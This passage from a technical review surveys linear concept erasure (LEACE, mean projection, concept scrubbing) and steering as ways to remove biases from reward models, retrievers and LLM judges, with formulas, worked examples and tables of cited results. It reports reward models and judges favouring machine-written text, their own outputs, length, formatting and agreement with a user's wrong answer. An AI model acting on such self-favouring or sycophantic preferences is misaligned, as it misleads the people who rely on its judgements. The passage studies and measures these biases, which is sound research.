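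*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a worse case, in which the first projection removes the feature needed for the main task and leaves the target concept intact. This can happen when the classifier detects the concept through a correlated feature, such as correct grammar in machine-written text.

### LEACE and its whitening step

Mean projection equalizes the means, but it usually changes the vectors more than necessary. Belrose and colleagues derived least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), the linear edit (plus a constant) that achieves linear guardedness with the smallest average squared change.

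A small example from their paper shows why LEACE changes the vectors less than mean projection does. Each vector has two entries. The first is +1 or −1 at random and unrelated to the concept. The second is the first entry plus the concept label, which is also +1 or −1. Only the second entry depends on the concept, so mean projection sets it to 0, which makes the average squared change 2. LEACE replaces the second entry with a copy of the first. This hides the label equally well but keeps the part of the second entry that is unrelated to the label, so the average squared change is only 1.

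In general, LEACE uses the correlations among all the activations to work out what to keep. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean of all the vectors. The edit proceeds as follows:

1. Subtract μ and multiply by W, the whitening matrix. Whitening rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions and its entries are uncorrelated. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, W is Σ^(−1/2).
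2. Apply P, which keeps only the component along the whitened difference of means, Wδ.
3. Undo the whitening with W⁺ and subtract the result from the original vector.

For two classes, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

LEACE therefore moves each vector along δ, as mean projection does, but by a different distance. Mean projection bases the distance on how far the vector extends along δ, while LEACE uses how far it extends along Σ⁻¹δ, which gives more weight to features where the groups differ by a lot compared with the ordinary variation among texts. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups, also finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that this direction matches δ when the noise within each class is equal in all directions. In that case the two methods make the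 same edit, except that mean projection sets the component along δ to zero and LEACE sets it to its average. Using the average is less likely to shift how often a model claims texts overall. *MidSteer* (2026) proves the equivalence for data with zero mean and equal variance in all directions.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on biographies represented by BERT, an older language model. A classifier predicted each person's profession from BERT's last layer, and its success rate differed between men and women in the same profession. Erasing gender reduced this difference from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered overall accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the difference rose to 0.158. A developer who erases authorship from a reward model and then retrains its readout could likewise bring back some of the bias.

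LEACE requires no training, but it needs a good estimate of Σ. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, that matrix has nearly 17 million entries. The 290 pairs of texts used to compute the "I wrote this" vector would be far too few to estimate Σ well, though they may be enough for a difference of means.

### Erasing at every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer doesn't stop later layers from computing it again, for example from tokens that the edit did not touch. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer:

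1. Run the labelled texts through the model up to the first layer, and fit LEACE to the activations there.
2. Apply the edit, and pass the edited activations on to the next layer.
3. Fit LEACE again to what arrives at that layer, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. Edits fitted separately to the unedited model could fail to erase the concept when applied together. INLP is unsuitable for this procedure because it removes so many dimensions at each layer that the model's output would become gibberish.

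Belrose and colleagues used scrubbing to test whether language models rely on parts of speech. They measured how well each model predicted text after the edit, in bits per byte (lower is better). As a control, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. They also tried SAL, an older erasure method that is identical to mean projection when there are two classes. The last column shows a baseline that predicts tokens from their frequency alone.

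| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing parts of speech did great damage compared with random erasure, which did almost none, so the models evidently depend on this information or on something closely tied to it. The size of the effect also depends on the erasure method. The researchers point out that they would have overestimated how much the models rely on parts of speech if they had used only SAL. Mean projection could exaggerate a judge's reliance on authorship for the same reason.

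The random control is fairly lenient. A few random directions out of thousands carry little of the variation in the activations, while the directions for parts of speech may carry a lot, so some of the damage could come simply from removing more variation. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a stricter control, a random erasure matched for energy. The paper applies LEACE to narrower concepts in BERT and measures how much closer together the two sentences in a minimal pair become. At layer 11, erasing negation reduced the distance by about 10%, erasing sentiment by 7% and erasing entailment by 3%, compared with 0.1% for the control. Erasing the concepts therefore had more effect than random erasure, but most of the distance within each pair remained. Authorship is also a fairly narrow concept, and two answers by different authors usually differ in many more ways than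 the sentences in a minimal pair do.

Erasing a concept at one layer at a time can show where a model uses it. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase parts of speech from BERT this way, the model's predictions changed little until layer 8, and the largest effect came at layer 11. Probes detect parts of speech best at earlier layers. The layer where an authorship probe is most accurate may likewise be the wrong place to look for an effect on verdicts. With INLP, the largest effect came at layer 6, but INLP had removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE.

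### The score gap in a reward model

The theorem about equal means has a direct consequence for reward models, from which Fein and colleagues have removed several bias directions. A reward model with a linear readout gives a text the score w·x + c, where x is its final hidden state. The average gap between machine and human texts is therefore

gap = (w·μ_M + c) − (w·μ_H + c) = w·δ

Any edit that makes authorship linearly guarded at the last layer makes the two means equal, so the gap is zero for any readout weights. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that the gap is zero for every linear readout only if the means are equal.

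This derivation holds whatever caused the gap, so erasure also removes any part of the gap that existed because the machine texts were better. A reward model with no average gap would probably underrate GPT-4's paper abstracts, which people also preferred.

One source can also win most comparisons even when the gap in average scores is zero. If machine texts score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, and human texts always score 0, both averages are 0 but the machine text wins 90% of the time. Outliers this extreme are unlikely in practice. But best-of-N sampling and pairwise benchmarks depend on which text scores higher, so researchers should report win rates along with average scores.

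The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies that are guarded for gender overall, although a classifier could still detect gender among the nurses. To prevent this, they train each INLP classifier on examples from a single randomly chosen profession. A reward model could similarly favor machine text in programming and human text in fiction, with the two preferences cancelling out overall. The equivalent solution would be to train each classifier on a single type of task. On new kinds of text, even the overall guarantee may fail, because the means may differ from those in the data used to fit the edit.

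### A worked example

Suppose a reward model's final hidden state has only two entries, style and quality. Human texts average (0, 0) and machine texts average (1, 0.4), so machine texts have a distinctive style and are also somewhat better. The readout weights are (0.5, 1). The average gap is

0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.9

If style deserves no credit, 0.5 of this gap is favoritism and 0.4 is merit.

Mean projection removes the direction of δ = (1, 0.4). Removing a direction from the vectors has the same effect on scores as removing it from the weights, so the new weights are

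(0.5, 1) − (0.9/1.16) × (1, 0.4) ≈ (−0.28, 0.69)

where 1.16 is δ·δ. The average gap is now −0.28 + 0.69 × 0.4 = 0. But a machine text now loses by 0.28 to a human text of equal quality, and the model's sensitivity to quality has fallen by 31%. LEACE gives the same weights if the noise within each class is equal in all directions.

If the researchers compute the direction from quality-matched pairs, the machine and human texts differ only in style, so the direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves weights of (0, 1). Texts of equal quality then get equal scores, and machine texts keep the average lead of 0.4 that comes from their higher quality.

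| Edit | Weight on style | Weight on quality | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Remove (1, 0.4), equal noise | −0.28 | 0.69 | 0 |
| LEACE, quality varies twice as much as style | −0.37 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Remove (1, 0), from quality-matched pairs | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Remove (1, −0.2), from badly matched pairs | 0.21 | 1.06 | 0.63 |

In the third row, the standard deviation of quality among texts from one source is twice that of style. This makes style the more reliable sign of authorship, so LEACE relies on it more and preserves more of the sensitivity to quality, but the penalty on machine style is larger than before. Every linear edit that guards authorship involves this trade-off. If the new weights are a for style and b for quality, a zero gap requires a + 0.4b = 0, so the more the model rewards quality, the more it has to penalize machine style. A typical machine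 text has to be 0.4 better than a human text to tie with it.

Erasing the matched direction avoids this because it does not prevent a probe from predicting authorship in the full dataset. Machine texts are still better on average, so a probe could still use quality to predict who wrote a text. If an experimenter took that probe's success to mean the erasure had failed, and kept erasing until the probe did no better than guessing, the extra erasure would also remove the merited part of the gap.

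Matching also depends on the graders being unbiased. In the last row of the table, the graders overrate machine texts by 0.2, so the machine text in each "matched" pair is 0.2 worse than the human text. Removing the resulting direction leaves a bonus of 0.21 for machine style, about two-fifths of the original favoritism. A panel of LLMs could cause this error if it favors machine prose as the judge does.

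### The same cost in real models

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, measured a similar loss in Llama models. They gave the models sentence openings about people in different professions and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Some profession words, such as "plumber", suggest a gender by stereotype, while others, such as "waitress", state it by definition. They erased the stereotype at the last layer and checked whether the models still used the gender given by definition.

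The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Each number is the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when the stereotype or factual score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect. SPLICE, the researchers' own method, erases a concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and a second label.

| Effect on "he" over "she" | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
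| Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Factual gender | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed most of the stereotype's effect, leaving a slight effect in the opposite direction. They differed much more in how much factual information they preserved. SPLICE preserved the most, but it can also strengthen the factual effect, which it raised from 20.2 to 33.2 in Llama 2 13B.

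Holstege and colleagues also prove that all three methods lead to the same predictions if the developer retrains the readout without regularization (a penalty on large weights). The choice among them matters only if the developer keeps the readout fixed or retrains it with regularization. Most experiments on judges leave the model's weights unchanged, so the choice matters there. A reward-model version of SPLICE could preserve the covariance with human quality ratings, but it would still have to satisfy a + 0.4b = 0 in the worked example. It would keep the model sensitive to quality but penalize machine style more heavily.

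### LLM judges and earlier layers

The derivation for reward models partly carries over to an LLM judge that answers "1" or "2". The model computes a score for each possible token before converting the scores to probabilities, and the difference between the scores for "1" and "2" is a linear function of the final normalized activations. The concept to erase is "the machine text comes first". If the activations have the same mean whether the machine text comes first or second, the judge's average preference for machine text, measured by this difference in scores, is zero. As with the reward model, this also removes any average preference that the machine texts deserved.

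*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, predictions with two options cannot reveal the erased concept, but that predictions with more options can reveal it completely, even if the classifier making them is linear apart from the final conversion to probabilities. A judge that gives marks from 1 to 10 chooses among more than two options, so its marks could still depend on authorship.

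The guarantee about scores doesn't hold when the erasure is applied at an earlier layer, because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose that after an erasure, human texts have the values −1 and 1 equally often along some direction, while machine texts always have the value 0, so both average 0. If the next layer replaces negative values with 0, as many neural networks do, the human average becomes 0.5 and the machine average stays at 0. The means differ again, and a linear readout can use that difference. This could happen in practice, since Quaremba and colleagues found that machine texts occupy a narrower region of activation space than human texts.

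Concept scrubbing would remove the new difference at the next layer it edits, but a nonlinear step between two edits could still use the difference in spread. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

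## Erasing bias directions from reward models and text embeddings

No published experiment seems to have erased an authorship direction from an LLM judge or a reward model and then measured its preferences, though several have come close. Ackerman and Panickssery removed such a direction but never asked the model which text was better. Mahbub and Feng made judges worse at recognizing their own answers, but they edited the answers, not the activations. Barzdukas and colleagues changed activations and measured preferences, but they steered the judge by adding vectors. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) likewise adds and subtracts bias directions "rather than erase a direction". *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) uses internal directions to switch off a judge's position and length bias.

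The closest evidence comes from one experiment that erased a direction for machine-written text from search models, and others that erased other concepts from reward models and text embeddings.

### A machine-text direction in search models

A neural retriever ranks passages for a search query. It turns the query and each passage into vectors, called embeddings, and scores each passage by the dot product of its embedding with the query's. For a given query, the score is linear in the passage's embedding, just as a reward model's score is usually linear in its last hidden state. The retriever's weights are the query's embedding, so they change with each query.

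In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. Each dataset contains human-written passages and machine-written versions meant to preserve their meaning. The preference score is the human-written share of the top five results minus the machine-written share, with higher positions weighted more, so −1 means that all five are machine-written. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages labelled as relevant or irrelevant favored machine-written text on every dataset, while the other eight had mixed preferences.

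To erase the preference, Huang and colleagues averaged the difference between machine and human embeddings over 1,100 pairs of passages. They then removed every passage's component along this average direction. The pairs always came from datasets other than the one they were testing. The table shows the average preference on five datasets:

| Retriever | Before | After | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
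| ANCE | −0.093 | −0.009 | 10% |
| RetroMAE | −0.123 | −0.059 | 48% |
| coCondenser | −0.142 | −0.074 | 52% |
| TAS-B | −0.150 | −0.098 | 65% |
| DRAGON | −0.105 | −0.070 | 67% |

Llama 2 wrote these machine passages. With passages by Qwen3-32B instead, the projection still reduced the preference in 23 of 25 combinations of retriever and dataset.

Part of the remaining preference probably comes from the mismatch between datasets. If the new dataset's own machine–human difference has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the erased direction, the projection leaves a remainder 60% as long as the original difference (√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6). How much this remainder affects the ranking depends on the queries. The ranking measure covers only the top five results, so it can show a preference even when the average scores are equal.

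Because the score is linear in the embedding, removing the direction can reduce the preference whatever the direction encodes, so the result doesn't show that the retrievers represent authorship. Huang and colleagues think the direction encodes surface properties such as fluency. In MS MARCO, a common training dataset, relevant passages are more predictable to a language model than the rest. Machine-written passages are also more predictable than human-written ones, so a retriever that learns to reward the style of relevant passages would also reward machine text. But predictability alone explains very little, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in absolute value.

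Training experiments support this account. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO moved three other retrievers toward machine text, and *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reports the same shift on two other datasets. Huang and colleagues trained retrievers using passages relevant to other queries as the irrelevant examples. The average preference was only −0.023, compared with −0.097 under standard training. The relevant and irrelevant examples came from the same pool, so style could no longer separate them. These retrievers were also less accurate.

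The machine–human direction also overlaps with the direction that separates relevant from irrelevant passages, so erasing the machine–human direction may remove some information about relevance. Similarly, erasing authorship from a judge may remove information about quality.

### Length and hedging in reward models

Fein and colleagues tested erasure on five reward models, four recent ones and an older one based on DeBERTa. They applied mean projection to the final hidden state and left the readout weights unchanged.

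The length experiment used three answers to each of many grade-school math problems: a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer that a model had made two to three times longer. The length direction came from the difference between the long and concise correct answers. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is long or concise.

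| Reward model | Accuracy with concise correct answer | Accuracy with long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa evidently scored 83.7% by choosing the longer text, since it couldn't distinguish concise correct answers from incorrect ones. Its fall to 46.6% is therefore a success. The newer models instead penalized long answers, perhaps because their developers had tried to train out a preference for length. The projection reduced the gap between the two columns in all five models, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

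Erasing the bias directions only slightly reduced average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The largest losses were 2.2 points for DeBERTa and 1.9 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues' statistical test rules out an average loss of 5 points. That threshold is lenient, but the measured losses are well below it.

The corrections transferred less consistently to other text. On RewardBench2, erasing the length direction lowered the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. That model penalized padding when the answer stayed the same, but already gave longer responses higher scores when the answers varied. Correcting for the padding penalty slightly increased its bias toward longer responses.

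The researchers used the same method on hedging. Reward models often scored a wrong answer stated directly higher than a correct one that began with "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and erasing the hedging direction reduced this drop to about zero. Results for answer position were mixed. On one set of multiple-choice math questions, erasure greatly reduced DeBERTa's bias toward certain positions but made no difference for Skywork-Llama-8B.

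### Formatting in reward models

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied formatting, which is part of the style of much machine-written text. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type and one in plain text. They passed both through sparse autoencoders and looked for features that responded more strongly to the Markdown version across many pairs. They switched off the top ten features in the early layers of six reward models, all based on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. One responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

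The researchers evaluated the models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect responses. In its Easy comparisons the correct response has the better formatting, in the Hard ones the incorrect response does, and in the Normal ones the two have the same formatting. The table gives average accuracy across the six models:

| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
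| Ten features switched off | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Fixed formatting vector subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Switching off the features raised accuracy on the Hard comparisons by 7.3 points. It lowered accuracy on the Easy ones by 5.1 points, as one would expect if the models had been using formatting as a shortcut. Accuracy on the Normal comparisons, which measure how well the models judge content, fell by only one point. But about 70% of the gap between Easy and Hard remained (30 points, down from 42), so the ten features evidently don't capture everything about presentation that influences these models.

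The last row shows the results of direct activation suppression, in which Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer. Accuracy fell to near chance overall, and in two models the bias reversed. Skywork's accuracy, for example, was 20.8% on Easy comparisons and 81.5% on Hard ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the difference vector mixes formatting with content, and that effective debiasing requires sparse features.

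That conclusion is too broad. Subtracting the same vector from every text, formatted or not, is a form of steering, so the result is weak evidence about projection. The method may also remove too much, because much of the difference that earlier layers add to the residual stream carries over to later layers. Subtracting the full difference at every layer can therefore remove the same shift several times. Concept scrubbing avoids this by fitting its edits one layer after another. Fein and colleagues removed whole directions without using sparse features and kept most of the accuracy, though at the final layer and for other biases.

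Sparse features also helped reduce a bias toward politeness. When Sun and colleagues added phrases such as "glad to help" to incorrect answers, Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. Switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The test used only 200 math and coding problems.

### Agreement and confidence

Erasure did much worse on a reward model's tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and found the direction that separates agreeing with the suggestion from disagreeing with it. They then counted two kinds of agreement. Harmful agreement means preferring a user's wrong answer to a question that the model gets right without a suggestion. Helpful agreement means preferring a user's correct answer to a question that the model would otherwise get wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B shows the problem most clearly:

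| Benchmark | Harmful agreement | Helpful agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC (math) | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| PlausibleQA (factual questions) | 26.5% → 23.2% | 70.1% → 27.5% |
| BigBench (mixed tasks) | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |

The erasure cut helpful agreement by 43 to 69 points but harmful agreement by at most 14, and it increased harmful agreement on the math questions. After the erasure, the model accepted correct suggestions on the math questions about as often as it would by choosing at random among the four options.

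A user's suggestion is evidence about the correct answer, and it is most useful when the model would otherwise be wrong. The erased direction does not distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. Erasing machine authorship from a judge's activations could cause the same problem. If machine answers in some field are usually better, the judge would lose some evidence about quality along with the source of its favoritism.

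The same kind of erasure can help one model and harm another. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and whether the model could pick out the correct answer. Erasing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The Llama model's preference for confident wording contained useful information, and full erasure removed much of it. Removing only half of each component left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

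### Model style

Fein and colleagues also measured how much reward models favor the style of particular language models, which is the closest they come to authorship. For a language model m, a prompt x and a response y, they first compute how predictable m finds the response:

s_m = (1/number of bytes in y) × Σ log P_m(token | x and the tokens before it)

They then subtract the median of the same quantity for the other language models in a panel of ten:

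Δs_m = s_m − median of s_p over the other models p

Δs_m is high when a response is much more predictable to m than to the other models. The subtraction matters because some text is predictable to every model. The bias measure is the rank correlation between Δs_m and the reward over 4,800 responses.

The average size of this correlation was only 0.08 to 0.12 in the five reward models, but some individual values were larger. In all five, the highest correlation was with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.18 to 0.37). The lowest value was −0.23, for DeBERTa and Gemma-2-9B.

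A preference shared by all five reward models fits these numbers better than self-preference does. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a correlation of −0.05 with the style of Qwen3-0.6B, its closest relative on the panel, but 0.37 with that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The measure also doesn't control for quality, so good responses may simply be relatively predictable for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

In an appendix, Fein and colleagues used one round of INLP to remove a style direction from each reward model's final activations. This removed most of the linearly detectable style signal, lowering the AUC of a linear style classifier from between 0.66 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.62. They don't report rewards or preferences after the removal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias went away too.

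In their impact statement, however, they say that a simple global correction such as a linear probe "cannot work" for style, because the signal is entangled with content and may come from several nonlinear sources that depend on the prompt. They did not test this claim about style on rewards, and it is too strong in one respect. Linear erasure can remove all covariance between the final activations and a numerical label such as Δs_m. With a linear readout, the Pearson correlation between reward and style would then be exactly zero on the data used to fit the edit, even if nonlinear processing had produced the original correlation.

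The concern about prompts is better founded, because a bias can disappear overall and persist within each prompt. Fein and colleagues tested an earlier method that adjusts rewards for length. Across all prompts together, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. Best-of-N sampling compares responses to one prompt, so the within-prompt correlation matters more there. Projecting out directions computed from the longest and shortest responses to each prompt lowered that correlation to 0.035.

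### Source and author traits in text embeddings

Some of the largest gains from erasure come from text embeddings that no judge uses. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) applied LEACE to ten embedding models. These models place texts with similar meanings close together, but their embeddings also reflect where a text comes from. When the researchers grouped a mix of congressional bill summaries and newspaper articles by their embeddings, many groups contained mostly one source, even though both covered the same policy topics.

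After LEACE removed the source, the groups matched the topics better for all ten models. The purity score for GIST-small (how far each group consists of a single topic) rose from 0.38 to 0.55. Erasing language had an even larger effect. Given a summary of a Swiss court case in German or Italian, the model E5-large ranked the same case's summary in the other language first 17.5% of the time before the erasure and 82.6% after. Edits fitted to one dataset did not harm performance on unrelated benchmarks.

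This is an easier problem than correcting a judge. The researchers compare the edited vectors directly, so no later layer can compute the source again. They also fit LEACE to the same texts that they then search or group, so the average vector is the same for every source in that collection. Finally, the source is irrelevant when matching texts by topic, whereas a machine-written answer may deserve a higher score from a judge than a human one.

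Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to judging in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*. They trained classifiers to predict from a language model's activations whether an answer on a Stack Exchange forum had received a high score from users. The activations came from the question and answer alone, but these can contain hints about the author's traits, such as their country or standing on the site. The researchers erased one such trait at a time with SAL and trained a new classifier on the edited activations.

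They measured bias only among helpful answers, as the difference between groups of authors in how often the classifier recognized those answers as helpful. This keeps real differences in helpfulness out of the measure, much as quality-matched pairs do. As a control, they removed 50 random directions. The table shows the bias in percentage points, averaged over three language models:

| Forum and trait | No erasure | Random directions | Trait erased |
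|---|---|---|---|
| StackOverflow, reputation | 8.6 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| StackOverflow, country | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| English, reputation | 9.8 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| English, country | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| English, display name | 9.9 | 8.4 | 9.1 |

On StackOverflow, erasing reputation removed nearly all the bias and lowered accuracy only from 69.2% to 68.4%. Removing random directions had very little effect there, so the result depended on which directions were removed. On the English forum, erasing country or display name reduced the bias less than removing random directions did, so the small drop from 9.9 to 9.1 is not evidence that erasing those concepts worked.

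The display-name result may also reflect crude labels, since the researchers had sorted names into groups automatically. When they instead used the writers' self-descriptions and removed the 50 directions in the activations that varied most closely with those descriptions, the display-name bias on the English forum fell to 6.2 points. "Machine-written" is also a crude label because it covers many models and styles, so a direction fitted to it may miss some of the cues a judge uses.

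This experiment trained a new classifier on the edited activations instead of testing a fixed judge. The classifier could have learned to use any usable trace of reputation that remained, so this was a demanding test of the erasure, and the classifier still showed almost no bias. But it could also adapt to the edited activations, which may have kept the loss of accuracy small. A judge with fixed weights cannot adapt, so it might lose more accuracy.

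### What separates the successes from the failures

The successful edits to reward models mostly used text pairs that differed in the unwanted feature but not in merit. Fein and colleagues took their length direction from pairs of correct answers to the same question, and Sun and colleagues found formatting features in answers with identical words. The agreement direction came from pairs in which the answer changed. Its usefulness also depended on whether the user was right, which a single direction can't account for.

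How well a probe detects a concept after the edit is a poor guide to how much the bias has shrunk. When Fein and colleagues removed one length direction from Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, a new classifier could still detect length with an AUC of 0.77, even though projection had reduced that model's length gap from 11.8 to 3.0 points. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the AUC fell further, to 0.59, but the gap only shrank from 7.5 to 5.5 points. The classifier and behavioral tests removed slightly different directions, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a readout can be insensitive to information that a probe finds, or highly sensitive to the little that remains.

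Models also differ in how they use the same feature. Sun and colleagues took the formatting features found in Skywork and switched them off in Tulu, another reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B. Tulu's accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, a far larger gain than with features chosen for Tulu itself. But accuracy on Normal comparisons, where formatting gives no advantage, fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. An authorship direction found in one judge could similarly reduce favoritism in another while making it worse at judging content. Researchers would only notice this if they tested the judge on pairs in which both texts have the same source.

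The strength of the concept's signal also matters. Fan and colleagues found that LEACE improved matching most when a single direction accounted for much of the variation among the embeddings (r = 0.79). It did not improve matching for English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a few articles each. LEACE may work better on machine authorship, since Quaremba and colleagues saw human and machine Wikipedia texts separate along the two strongest components of Llama's activations. It would probably help less with self-preference, because a judge's own answers may differ only slightly from those of other models.

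For a judge, the best training pairs would be human answers and machine rewrites with the same content, like the passages that Huang and colleagues used. Such pairs would keep most differences in quality out of the direction. But Shan and colleagues found that AI editing leaves different stylistic traces from AI writing, so a direction fitted to rewrites might miss part of what makes a judge favor answers that a machine wrote from scratch.

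## Steering judges away from biased verdicts

Researchers have changed judges' biased verdicts by steering. Like erasure, steering edits activations along a chosen direction, but it makes the same edit to every input. At one layer, it replaces the activation vector h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a fixed vector and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Suppose v has length 1 and two answers have the values 3 and 1 along it. Steering with α = −2 changes these values to 1 and −1, so the answers still differ by 2. Erasure sets both values to 0.

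In a reward model with a linear readout, adding a fixed vector αv to the last hidden state changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking of the answers stays the same even if v captures the whole reason for the favoritism. In an LLM judge that replies "1" or "2", steering at the last layer makes one reply more likely, regardless of which answer is in that position. To turn a judge against its own answer whichever order the answers appear in, steering has to happen early enough for later layers to combine the vector with information about the two answers.

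### Vectors built from verdicts

Barzdukas and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the judge in the tram example. Llama compared its own one-sentence summaries of 1,000 XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's. The gold judges were Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only one of the two prompts identified which summary was Llama's.

Without labels, Llama chose its own summary with an average probability of 0.52, while the gold judges preferred Llama's summary in 48% of pairs. With labels, Llama's average rose to 0.72. The labels therefore accounted for most of the gap between Llama's average and the gold judges' rate, although individual verdicts could be biased under either prompt.

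The researchers built vectors in two ways. The contrastive method takes the difference between two averages:

v = (average h for unbiased verdicts) − (average h for biased verdicts)

They recorded the activations at every layer for the last ten tokens. Adding this vector should push Llama's activations away from those that precede a biased verdict and toward those that precede an unbiased one.

The other method finds the vector by gradient descent, with the model's own weights frozen. It minimizes

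loss = −log P(Y₊) − log(1 − P(Y₋))

where Y₊ is the reply that chooses GPT-3.5's summary, Y₋ is the reply that chooses Llama's, and both probabilities come from the steered model. The researchers trained this vector for 20 steps at layer 14. They used only cases of illegitimate self-preference, and of those only the fifth in which Llama had been most confident in its own summary. In all of these cases the right answer was GPT-3.5's summary, so a vector that made Llama always choose GPT-3.5's summary would achieve a very low loss.

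Both vectors come from comparing two groups of verdicts rather than texts by different authors, so they may contain anything that distinguishes the groups, including the reply itself. For example, one version of the paper's labelled prompt asks Llama to answer "Mine" or "Other", and a vector could work with that prompt just by making Llama more likely to answer "Other".

### What the vectors changed

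In the tram example, steering with the contrastive vector changed Llama's verdict to favor GPT-3.5's summary. The table shows the share of verdicts each method reversed. Only reversals of illegitimate self-preference are improvements.

| Method | Illegitimate self-preference | Legitimate self-preference | Unbiased agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that warns of the bias | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
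| Contrastive vector, labels shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Contrastive vector, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized vector, labels shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimized vector, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the biased verdicts, but all four also reversed between 47% and 93% of the verdicts in which Llama had rightly chosen its own summary.

The row for the warning prompt is probably mislabelled, because a reminder about bias is unlikely to reverse every legitimate verdict while leaving every biased one unchanged. The numbers make sense if the row's last two columns give the share of correct verdicts that Llama kept, which is how the researchers define stability. The row for the optimized vector with labels may have the same problem, since it shows far more reversals among correct verdicts than among biased ones.

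Whether a method helps overall depends on how common each kind of verdict is. The human annotators' rates of agreement with the gold judges imply that illegitimate self-preference made up between 11% and 22% of the verdicts they checked. Suppose that 100 verdicts include 17 cases of illegitimate self-preference, 41 of legitimate self-preference and 42 of unbiased agreement. Without intervention, 83 verdicts would match the gold judges. The contrastive vector without labels would lower this to 54, and the optimized vector without labels would lower it to 59. Fine-tuning would leave it at about 83, because it would correct about eight verdicts and introduce about eight errors.

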